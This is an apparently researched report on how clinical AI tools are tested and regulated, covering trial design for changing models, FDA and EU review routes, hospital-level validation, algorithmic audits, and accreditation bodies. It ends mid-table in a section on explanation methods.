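### The comparison with drugs

London's examples are mostly drugs and operations, but a drug doesn't change the way software can. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital and every year. A generic manufacturer can avoid repeating the original trials by showing that its tablet has the same active ingredient and reaches the same level in the blood. There is no equivalent test for an opaque model. If the vendor retrains it, the new version may agree with the old one on most patients but fail on a group that the old one handled well.

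Penda built AI Consult so that its language model was easy to replace. When the trial stopped enrolling in July 2025, OpenAI already had stronger models than the one being tested, and the results came out a year later. Agweyu and colleagues therefore call their findings a "temporal benchmark". MASAI took nearly five years from the first woman enrolled to the final results. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based Treatment in Psychiatry* (2019) called it unrealistic to keep software unchanged for the length of most trials.

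How well software works also depends on its surroundings, such as the cameras, the record system and the way staff write notes. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* therefore recommends that investigators describe the technical set-up at each site. This 2020 standard, known as CONSORT-AI, also recommends that they state which version they tested and whether it changed during the trial. Ko and colleagues found that only 23% of reports on generative tools gave full details of the version. A hospital reading one of the other reports may be unable to tell whether the product on offer is the version that did well.

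One reply is that a trial can test a policy for using the software, rather than a single fixed version of it. The policy would specify who sees the output, what they should do with it, and what checks a new version must pass before it reaches patients. If clinics that follow the policy do better than clinics that don't, the result covers the updates made during the trial. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026) describes a suitable design, the platform trial, in which investigators add new versions as extra groups and retire old ones under rules fixed in advance. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (2025) points out that for more than 30 years, early-stage drug trials have used designs that are adjusted as results come in.

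This answers part of the objection. A trial of a policy gives an average result across the versions used with patients, and the next version may differ from those more than they differed from each other. The policy also includes the institution. Penda already had regular clinical audits and peer review, so a hospital without them would be following a different policy even if it used the same software. According to *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), changing a model during a trial also risks exposing patients to an update before anyone has validated it.

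The hardest limit is the number of patients needed. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Enrolling that many at the Kenyan trial's rate would take well over two years, and few vendors will leave a language model unchanged for that long. A platform trial would also need large numbers of patients for each version that was judged separately.

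A cheaper option is to run one good trial and then test each new version on cases from that trial. Agweyu and colleagues plan to publish the anonymised notes, the model's advice and the doctors' ratings for the 2,000 visits they reviewed in depth. Anyone could give the same notes to a newer model and have doctors judge where its advice differs. That would detect a version that had become worse at spotting errors, but it couldn't show whether clinical officers would follow the new advice more often than they followed the old.

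## The case for relying on developers' tests and regulators' review

Someone has to test each new version of a clinical AI before it reaches patients, and the developer is the obvious candidate because it knows when the software has changed and can run the new version on stored cases the same day. Under central review, a public agency checks the developer's tests, and hospitals rely on that check much as they do when they buy a pacemaker.

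### Why one review might serve every hospital

AdvaMed (2025), a trade association for makers of medical technology, defends this arrangement. In comments quoted by MedTech Dive, it told the FDA that existing rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for validating a device's design and monitoring the device after sale. It added that duplicate requirements could undermine patient safety and innovation.

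The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) made a similar case to the FDA, saying that vendors must be accountable for the tools they sell. It argued that opaque models make flaws hard for a hospital to find, and that some hospitals, particularly rural ones, may lack the staff to keep measuring the tools' performance. In October 2026, provider groups argued that the makers of generative devices are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

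Vendors would like fewer rules and hospitals would like someone else to pay for the testing, so neither is a disinterested witness. Their case is strong anyway, largely because of the arithmetic. Suppose a clinic wants to check that a retinal image reader really has a sensitivity of about 87%, to within five percentage points either way. The number of patients with the disease that it needs is roughly

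1.96² × 0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 174.

If one diabetic patient in five has the disease, the clinic must photograph about 870 people, close to the 900 in the IDx-DR trial, and pay specialists to grade all the images. A large hospital could manage this for one tool. If 5,000 hospitals each did it, specialists would grade images from more than four million patients, even though one good study had already answered the question.

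Developers have an even greater advantage in detecting rare failures. Suppose a scan reader fails dangerously once in 10,000 scans. A hospital that reads 2,000 scans a year will see a failure about once in five years and may put it down to bad luck. A developer with 500 such customers will have about 100 cases a year, enough to notice if they all come from one make of scanner. But the developer learns of these failures only if hospitals recognise and report them.

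A developer can also test parts of the system that its customers never see. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, describe how Google tests generative tools. The developer tests the underlying language model first, then the product built on it, and continues after release. At each stage it uses exam-style questions with fixed answers, a second model that grades free text against written criteria, and human experts. Before a broad release, it may run a silent trial, in which the software runs on live patient cases but clinicians cannot see its output. Although all but two of the paper's 33 authors work at Google, they leave the safety of clinical workflows to the hospitals that adopt the tool, and warn that data held in separate organisations may limit monitoring.

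Central review also helps when a company keeps its model secret. The company can show a regulator its design, raw results and failures without revealing them to competitors, because American law protects trade secrets in these filings. But a hospital has no right to the same material, so it must trust a review it mostly can't read. FDA reviewers also generally assess the company's account of its tests rather than running the software on their own cases, so the quality of the review depends heavily on what evidence they demand.

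### Three routes to the American market

A company first states the tool's intended use, meaning what it does, for which patients, and who will use it. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and the class largely determines the review route. The company can ask the agency for advice before running its tests, as the IDx-DR investigators did when they set their passing marks. It then files its evidence and answers the reviewers' questions. If the FDA authorizes the tool, it publishes a summary.

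| Route | Devices | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the older one |
| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | General rules, plus any special rules for the new type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
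| Premarket approval | High risk | Valid scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |

According to the AHA, more than 96% of AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its new device is substantially equivalent to an older one, called the "predicate". The two devices must have the same intended use. Their technological characteristics can differ if this raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the company supplies data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Two image-reading devices can therefore be substantially equivalent even if they contain different neural networks.

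IDx-DR had no predicate in 2018, so it took the De Novo route. The FDA's decision created a new category, retinal diagnostic software, with special rules that require clinical data on sensitivity and specificity. Makers of later retinal software could then use the 510(k) route, with IDx-DR as the predicate.

A typical 510(k) filing for an image reader contains a comparison with the predicate, an analysis of what could go wrong, software and cybersecurity tests, the proposed label and a performance study. In that study the company often runs the tool on stored scans and compares its output with the judgement of several experts. If the tool is meant to assist a radiologist, the company may also compare radiologists' accuracy with and without it. The FDA rarely requires a randomised trial, which helps explain why Abulibdeh and colleagues could link so few of the authorised devices to one.

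Equivalence is a comparison with a device already on the market (the predicate), which may not be very good. Suppose each new tool can pass its study with a sensitivity three points below its predicate's, and then becomes the predicate for the next. After four generations, sensitivity could have fallen from 90% to 78% without any tool failing its study. The definition of equivalence allows this decline, but reviewers can refuse such a comparison or insist on a fixed minimum, so it won't necessarily happen.

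The AHA objects instead to the FDA's limit on how many uses a company can seek in one 510(k) filing. The maker of a tool that can detect several conditions may have to file several times, and it often passes the fees on to hospitals. The AHA would allow fewer filings in exchange for detailed plans to monitor the tool after sale.

### Updating a model under an agreed plan

A company normally has to file again with the FDA if it changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule works better for a hip implant than for a model that its developer wants to retrain every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review a set of future changes in advance. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress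 gave the FDA explicit authority for them in December 2022.

In the plan, the company first describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol covering which data it will use, how it will retrain the model, what tests the new version must pass, and how it will deliver the update and inform users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release any update that stays within it and passes the tests, and keeps the records itself. A change outside the plan, such as a new intended use, needs its own review.

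The value of an update plan depends on its tests. A hypothetical tool that looks for lung cancer must catch at least 90% of the 200 cancers in a fixed set of scans. The current version catches 180 and a retrained version catches 186, so the retrained version passes. But 20 of the 200 cancers are of an unusual type, and the retrained version catches only 10 of these, down from 18. Its gains on common cancers hide the loss. A plan that set a minimum sensitivity for the unusual type would have stopped this update, but 20 cases are too few to measure sensitivity precisely, so the company would also need a larger test set.

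These plans partly address the objection that software changes too fast for anyone to approve it. They work best if the vendor controls the model. A vendor that rents a language model from another company may not control when it changes, and the FDA notes that generative products may rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often".

### Software that never reaches the FDA

Hospitals use several kinds of software without FDA review, including AI scribes, exempt decision support and the risk scores that the agency has not regulated since January 2026. The same is true of scheduling and billing software, which falls outside device regulation, and of the models that hospitals build for their own patients and generally don't submit to the FDA.

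Some vendors decide that they don't need to file. MedTech Dive reported that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature in 2024 that turns users' data into wellness advice, and said it needed no submission. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis score for years without an FDA clearance, though sepsis alarms count as devices. A hospital therefore can't tell from the lack of a clearance alone whether a tool is low-risk, exempt or merely unreviewed.

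The AHA wants the exemption for decision support to extend to any new monitoring standards, partly because hospitals often need such tools for only a few months. This is hard to reconcile with its argument that opaque models are too difficult for hospitals to check, which applies equally to opaque models that no regulator has reviewed.

### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might review generative tools that count as devices. The paper is not guidance, or even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later.

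The FDA's usual method is to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the paper's admission that, for generative devices, the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical". In the retinal example, about 174 cases of disease are enough to measure how often one tool misses one condition. If a generative tool can perform 300 tasks and each needs as many cases, the developer must have experts grade 52,200 of them, and start again when the model changes. Even that may be too few, because the cases within a task vary much more than photographs of a retina do.

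The FDA suggests concentrating effort where the risk is greatest, and places each function of a device on two axes. The first is what the function does, which ranges from only giving information, to directing an action, to taking an action under a health professional's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a score for the risk of a future heart problem, which directs nobody, with an instruction to go to an emergency department.

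Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the scheme resembles the way engineers already assess medical devices, by the probability and severity of harm. Supervision matters because it affects the probability. If a tool is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 cases and clinicians catch eight of those errors, two reach patients; with no clinician, all ten do. But the figure of eight is an assumption, and the FDA would need evidence of how often busy clinicians catch a fluent and plausible mistake. Covington notes that the paper also doesn't settle which generative functions are devices at all, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid fits the three existing risk classes.

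For review before sale, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach inspired by how doctors qualify, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). It would begin with benchmarks, which are reusable tests of clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. "Clinical confirmation" would follow, to find problems that benchmarks miss. The options Lenz lists for this step include running the tool on past patients' records, a silent trial, tests with actors playing patients, clinicians' judgement of the output, and a prospective study. The FDA would evaluate the finished product as users will see it, which is sensible because the same language model can behave quite differently under another vendor's instructions.

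The comparison with doctors is weaker than it seems. Examiners can test a young doctor on a small part of medicine because people who know that part usually know much of the rest. Nobody has shown that this holds for language models, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that a model may already have met the test questions in its training data. Unlike a doctor, a model can also change overnight when a newer version replaces it.

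The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It has suggested this trade for other devices, but Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, writes that the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice.

Many vendors build on a language model they don't own, and the paper offers a partial remedy. The model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with the FDA in a "master file". With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to that file in its own submission without necessarily seeing the contents. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this with drugs, where the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA its ingredients and keep them from the drug company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a master file would not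 amount to approval of the model, and that the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. This is the best use of confidential review in the paper, but it works only if the few companies that make the leading models choose to take part.

### What the comments disputed

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Many providers wanted developers to be responsible. Business groups mostly accepted grading devices by risk but argued about what should follow from it.

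The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports using the two axes to guide how much evidence a company should supply, but not as a new way of classifying devices. It says the line between informing and directing is unclear, and fears that a small difference in wording could bring a large difference in regulation. Companies would then design their products around the line. It also wants the FDA to test defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, rather than general "competency". This would make safety claims clearer, because a hospital can repeat a test of a defined task, but someone would still have to choose which of the hundreds of tasks to test.

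Another dispute is over what the FDA should compare a tool with. ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, says it should be the care that patients would realistically get without the tool (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In a hypothetical area with few doctors, 100 patients have an urgent illness. Doctors would recognise it in 95 of them if they saw them all, and the tool would recognise it in 90. But if only 60 of the patients can see a doctor in time, doctors will recognise just 57 cases, and the tool would do far more good than the care on offer. The argument is sound for that area, but it does not support using the same tool in a city hospital where all 100 would see a doctor. A clearance on these grounds would therefore have to restrict where hospitals use the tool.

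Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over software that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices. The comparison with medical training blurs that division.

### The European system

In the EU, notified bodies review medical devices, rather than a single agency. These are independent and often private organisations designated by national authorities, and a company chooses and pays the one that reviews its device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or higher and needs a notified body's certificate. It is in Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

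The notified body examines the company's quality system and its technical and clinical evidence. A certificate lasts up to five years, with an audit at least once a year. Europe has no direct counterpart to the 510(k) route, although a company can rely on clinical data from an equivalent device under strict conditions. Companies may look for a lenient notified body. National authorities can limit this problem by withdrawing a body's designation. In the United States, companies have no alternative to the FDA.

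The AI Act adds requirements for any AI medical device that a notified body must assess. The developer must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of its training and test data, keep technical records, build in automatic logs, explain the tool's limits to users, and design it so that people can oversee it. The notified body checks these points as part of its device assessment. Hospitals' duties include following the instructions, assigning competent staff to oversee the tool, and monitoring how it works. The Act also has an equivalent of the American change plan. If a model continues to learn after sale, changes that the developer specified at the first assessment do not trigger a new assessment.

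Most of these requirements do not apply yet. Those for medical devices were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 August 2028. For certain other high-risk systems, including software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, the new date is 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct requirements and regulating their AI through device law.

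Since August 2025, the EU has required companies that release new general-purpose models there to give technical documentation to businesses that build on them, with an exception for some open models. This documentation is compulsory and goes to the vendor, unlike the FDA's master files, which would be voluntary and would go to the regulator.

The duties for high-risk systems will apply to a tool already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older device for years without its developer having to meet those duties.

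## The case for hospital testing and independent audits

A regulator reviews a tool once on behalf of all the hospitals that might buy it, using evidence from patients who may differ from those at any particular hospital. Supporters of local testing therefore think each hospital should test the tool on its own patients before relying on it, and keep testing it afterwards. Many of them also want auditors to look for failures that don't show up in average figures.

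### Why a good result elsewhere may not carry over

Developers usually test a predictive model first on patients like those it learned from, and then on patients from another place or period, a step called external validation. Alexey Youssef and colleagues, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, think people rely too heavily on this second test. Studies of whether the model is useful in practice should come next, but few people do them, so one good external result often becomes the last check before a hospital adopts the model. Researchers also tend to choose outside data because it is available, whether or not it resembles data from the hospitals that will use the model.

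Some models depend on how a hospital works as well as on its patients' biology. Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where patients, treatment and record-keeping all differ. They point out that after criticism of its sepsis score, Epic announced that it would tune the score to each hospital's patients, which amounts to giving up on one model for all hospitals. Instead of one-off external validation, they want local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before every deployment and at intervals afterward.

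Van Calster and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that nobody should call a model "validated". Their examples show how much a model's performance can change between tests. In one, researchers tested a model of hospital deaths from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Judging by the spread of results, deaths at a new site could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number predicted.

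Another model detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on factors like the make of scanner and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill came from the circumstances in which the hospital took the X-ray, which will be different at another hospital.

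Performance also changes over time. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Its AUROC did not steadily decline, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed the change.

The two papers give conflicting advice on external validation. Van Calster and colleagues recommend more of it, at many sites, followed by a local test. This seems the better advice because a study at many sites shows how much a model's performance tends to vary. A small hospital needs to know that because its own results will be imprecise.

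### A local validation, step by step

Suppose a hospital is considering a score that warns of sepsis, and about 7% of its admissions develop the condition. Before looking at any results, the team writes down who will receive the alerts, what those people should do in response, and what counts as sepsis. Billing codes, the start of antibiotics and a doctor's review of the notes will each identify somewhat different patients. The team also decides when an alert counts as a success, because even a correct alert doesn't help if it arrives an hour after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. If the team made these decisions after seeing the results, it could choose whichever definition made the tool look best.

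The team then replays the model on past admissions. It must give the model only the information that was in the record at each moment. A diagnosis code that a clerk added after discharge, for example, would reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict. If the model is secret, the hospital needs a version it can run on old records, or it must send the records to the vendor and trust the vendor's results.

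Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, which here is the patients with sepsis. For 100 cases, the hospital needs

100 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,430 admissions.

A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year has about 1,430 admissions in seven weeks of records. The team uses these to calculate the AUROC and check calibration. If the average predicted risk is 10%, the model predicted 143 cases. If the hospital had only 100, the model overestimated the risk, and the team can often correct this by rescaling the predictions.

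Subgroups are much harder to check. If the score catches 80 of the 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 71% to 87%. A group that makes up a tenth of admissions would have only about 10 of those cases. If the score catches 8 of them, the interval runs from 44% to 97%, so the score could be missing more than half of the group's cases or almost none. Collecting 100 cases from this group would take about 14,300 admissions, or 17 months at the larger hospital and more than nine years at one with 1,500 admissions a year. Most hospitals could check small groups only by pooling their records with those of other hospitals.

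Next the team chooses a threshold. In this invented example it compares the net benefit of two.

| Per 1,430 admissions | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 80 | 60 |
| False alerts | 206 | 83 |
| Positive predictive value | 28% | 42% |
| Net benefit if staff accept nine false alerts per true one | 57.1 | 50.8 |
| Net benefit if staff accept four | 28.5 | 39.3 |

The lower threshold is better if staff will tolerate nine false alerts for each real case, and the higher one is better if they will tolerate only four. The vendor cannot choose for the hospital, because the choice depends on how many nurses are on duty and what else they would be doing.

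Next, the hospital runs a silent trial on current patients, with the output hidden from clinicians. This can reveal faults that a replay misses, such as laboratory results that reach the software too late to be useful. It also tests the threshold on new patients, which is necessary because a threshold usually performs slightly better on the records that the team used to choose it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 framework for hospitals, recommends a silent phase because good results on local records should not automatically justify use at the bedside.

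Youssef and colleagues would also use data from the silent trial to tune the model to the hospital, and they think even a small amount can help. But tuning changes the model, so the hospital would need to test it again on patients whose data it didn't use for tuning. It could set some patients aside for this or extend the trial. A silent trial also can't show how staff will respond to the alerts. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinical officers often ignored good advice.

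If the silent trial goes well, the hospital can turn the alerts on in one ward and add others gradually. It should decide beforehand what result would make it stop. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) recommends considering "hard stop" thresholds, which are minimum levels of performance below which the hospital withdraws the tool immediately. At the lower threshold in the example, the rule might be to stop if fewer than 15 of the first 100 alerts are correct. A tool with an actual positive predictive value of 28% would almost never trigger this rule, but one whose value had fallen to 7% almost always would.

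Results are harder to interpret once staff can see the alerts. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a useful model can make its own predictions seem wrong, because an alert will look false if it leads to treatment that prevents the illness. *From bedside to bench* also notes that validating a tool after deployment brings its own challenges. Introducing the tool in stages helps, because the hospital can compare the first ward with similar wards where the output is still hidden. The comparison is no longer possible once every ward has the tool, so the hospital should make it before then.

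### Looking for the worst mistakes

Local validation mostly measures average performance, and a tool that performs well on average can still fail badly on an uncommon kind of patient. An audit is a structured search for such failures, ideally by people who did not build the tool. Liu and colleagues adapted a general AI auditing method for medicine. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, applied it to software that finds hip fractures on emergency department X-rays, a different model from the one that relied on the make of scanner.

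By the usual measures, the software was excellent. It was trained on 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and tested on 400 new images from the same hospital, half of them showing fractures. Its AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It caught 95.5% of the fractures, missing nine, and cleared 99.5% of the other hips, with one false alarm. No doctor in the study matched either rate.

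In an audit of this kind, auditors first describe the tool's purpose and what should happen after it gives a result. In the hip audit, a detected fracture would lead to admission under the orthopaedic team. The auditors then list what could go wrong at each step and score each possible failure. Severity in the hip audit ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency ran from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). Auditors can add a score for how likely staff are to notice the failure before it does harm. They use the combined score to decide which risks to examine first, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety.

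The auditors also collect documents, earlier test results and data. They can rarely see a commercial model's code, but Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and seeing the outputs. The training data is a low priority too, since a model's errors on its training cases are a poor guide to its errors in use. A description of that data is more useful, because the model is likely to perform poorly on patient groups that are scarce in the data.

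Auditors look for patterns in the errors, compare groups of patients and try inputs that might break the tool. A radiologist who reviewed the hip software's errors found patients with abnormal bones more often than expected. The team rechecked the 400 images and found six that showed Paget's disease, which deforms bone, or a badly misshapen hip joint. The software was wrong on half of these, compared with 2.5% of all the images. It also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would easily see. The standard breakdowns by age, sex and type of fracture had not revealed either problem. In those, the software did at least as well as the radiologists in every group except the nine subtlest fractures.

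Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tested the software on 81 images from Stanford University's medical centre in California. The AUROC was still 0.980, but at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, sensitivity fell to 75%. The software missed ten of the 40 fractures, which the researchers judged would make it clinically unusable there. A buyer who saw only the two AUROCs would not have known about this problem. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 brought sensitivity back to about 97%, with a specificity of about 88%. However, the researchers chose the new threshold on the same 81 images, so Stanford would have to confirm it on others.

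Comparing groups can also show that a model has learned the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues describe a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.87. The figure was 0.94 on images that showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, but only 0.77 on images without one. The model had partly learned to recognise the treatment, so it did worse on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

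A hospital that learns of such a weakness can sometimes work around it without changing the software, for example by sending every patient with a deformed hip straight to a radiologist. Liu and colleagues caution that exclusions like this may leave some groups with worse care than others. Exclusions also work only if staff can recognise the patients before the software reads the image.

The hip audit's main weakness is its small numbers. Three errors in six cases are compatible with a true error rate from about 12% to 88%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable, but say the purpose is to discover possible dangers. This is a reasonable defence, but it means an audit is better at raising concerns than at settling them. An audit may find nothing because the auditors looked in the wrong places. The auditors here also included people who had built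 the software, so the study shows what developers can find when they look hard, but not how much an outsider with less access would have found.

### Laboratories, certificates and accreditation

Liu and colleagues leave open who should carry out audits, partly because few people have all the clinical and technical skills needed. Some organisations propose to do the checking for hospitals, but most of them examine procedures rather than the tools themselves.

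| | What it checks | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance laboratory (proposed) | A tool's performance | Vendors, hospitals or government, depending on the design |
| Joint Commission certification | A hospital's procedures | The hospital |
| URAC accreditation for users | A hospital's or other user's procedures | The user |
| URAC accreditation for developers | A developer's procedures | The developer |

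The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, has proposed a network of private assurance laboratories that would test tools on behalf of many hospitals. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen make a good case for some kind of shared testing. They point out that a hospital can rely on a state licence instead of examining every new doctor from scratch.

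Judging by the hip software, a laboratory and a hospital could divide the testing between them. The software ranked patients well in both Adelaide and Stanford, so a laboratory could have tested its ranking once for many hospitals. The laboratory could also have gathered enough patients with Paget's disease to measure the error rate properly, which one hospital would struggle to do. But each hospital would still have had to check the threshold on its own X-rays.

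The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in June 2025, and the two published guidance that September (Joint Commission, 2025). *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* asks hospitals to put named people in charge of AI, protect patients' data, train staff and monitor the tools they use. It advises hospitals to ask vendors, before buying a tool, how they tested it and looked for bias, and whether they will tune or validate it on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. It also calls for more frequent checks on tools that influence clinical decisions than on those that help with paperwork. The two organisations state that the guidance is not intended to validate the tools.

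In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate based on this work. Any healthcare organisation can apply for the certificate, which covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and training. It does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026) reported the first award that August.

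A hospital could therefore earn the certificate while using a hip fracture detector that misses a quarter of fractures, as long as it had a suitable process for monitoring the detector. The certificate is still useful, because nobody will run a silent trial or enforce a stopping rule unless it is someone's job. But a patient who sees it might reasonably assume that someone outside the hospital has tested the software. The work also costs far more than the application. Palmieri and colleagues expect that hospitals will need substantial new investment to follow the guidance, and that continuous monitoring will be among the most expensive parts. They also expect that smaller hospitals may continue to rely on vendors' assurances.

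URAC, a nonprofit accreditor founded in 1990, runs an AI accreditation programme with separate standards for organisations that use AI and those that create it. The programme evaluates governance, transparency, risk management and oversight, according to Healthcare Innovation's *First Organizations Earn URAC’s AI Accreditation*. The first three organisations earned accreditation in August 2026, including Guidehealth, which qualified as both a developer and a user. URAC has since named eight accredited organisations. They include pharmacy businesses, a provider of online mental health care and a medical review company, but no hospital.

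URAC describes the programme in stronger terms than that list of standards seems to support. In Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*, URAC's leader calls the accreditation a "gold star" from someone independent who has "gone in behind the scenes and audited". URAC also wants patients to know that tools are trustworthy "as verified through testing and continuous monitoring". Reviewing a developer's procedures can establish that the developer tests its tools, but not what sensitivity a hospital should expect, which a laboratory's own measurements could show.

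### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

A laboratory that depends on vendors' fees will lose business if it fails too many products. A vendor that can choose its laboratory may look for a lenient one, as with Europe's notified bodies. CHAI's nearly 3,000 members include technology companies as well as health systems and patient groups, so a network it directed would answer partly to the industry whose products it tested.

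Palmieri and colleagues report that the Biden administration favoured CHAI's laboratories and the Trump administration opposes them. The opposition comes from fear that a private coalition with many industry members could entrench the dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator. This concern is separate from leniency, because even a strict laboratory could favour large companies if they alone could afford its fees or had a say in its standards.

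The organisations answer mainly by pointing to how they are set up. Griffin (2026), URAC's chief executive, stresses in *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation*, a presentation to state insurance legislators, that URAC is independent and does no consulting. Not consulting removes one conflict of interest, since an accreditor that also sold advice would be judging its own work, but URAC's income still comes from the organisations it accredits. The Coalition for Health AI emphasises that anyone can join and that it works by consensus. Open membership makes it less likely that a single vendor will control the coalition, though it doesn't help much if most members would prefer an easy test.

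Liu and colleagues propose that developers, hospitals and users carry out audits jointly, because each knows things the others don't. An auditor with no ties to the vendor may not get access to the model or its earlier test results, but one that works closely with the vendor may be reluctant to embarrass it.

Vendors could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign each product to a laboratory, so that a strict laboratory would not lose customers. Laboratories could also publish where their patients came from, how they defined the disease, the threshold they used and the number of errors. Another laboratory could then repeat the test, which would make it riskier to favour a client. The certificates now on offer rely on judgements about whether a company's governance is adequate, which are harder to repeat, so dependence on fees is a greater concern for them than it would be for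 a well-designed laboratory.

Hospitals could provide a further check on the laboratories. If a laboratory reported a sensitivity of 95% and several silent trials found 75%, either the tool worked less well in those hospitals or the laboratory had tested it badly. Other buyers would want to know which, but they would find out only if the hospitals published their results. A hospital that has already paid for a tool and trained its staff to use it has reasons not to publish a bad result.

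## Do explanations of complex models reveal unsafe behaviour?

An audit or a local validation can show that a model fails on certain patients without showing why. An explanation of the model's output might show the reason. Rudin thinks such explanations must sometimes be wrong, and Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that they justify trust in an individual output. Developers and auditors use explanations to look for faults in the model, ideally before it reaches patients, while clinicians use them at the bedside to decide whether to believe the model about a particular patient. The evidence is much better for the first use.

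### How the methods work

A saliency map, or heat map, colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

where S is the model's score for a disease and x is the brightness of a pixel. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, its gradient is 0.2, and the program colours it more strongly than a pixel with a gradient of 0.05. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, does a similar calculation on one of the network's last layers, which produces a blurrier map of whole regions. Another method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score changes.

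SHAP is a common method for explaining models that use numbers from a health record. It uses the Shapley value from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model gives an average patient a 10% risk of sepsis. A high lactate (a blood test result) alone would raise the risk to 30%, and old age alone would raise it to 20%. With both, the predicted risk is 60%. The credit each input gets depends on which one is added first, so SHAP averages over both orders.

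| | Points due to lactate | Points due to age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate added first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
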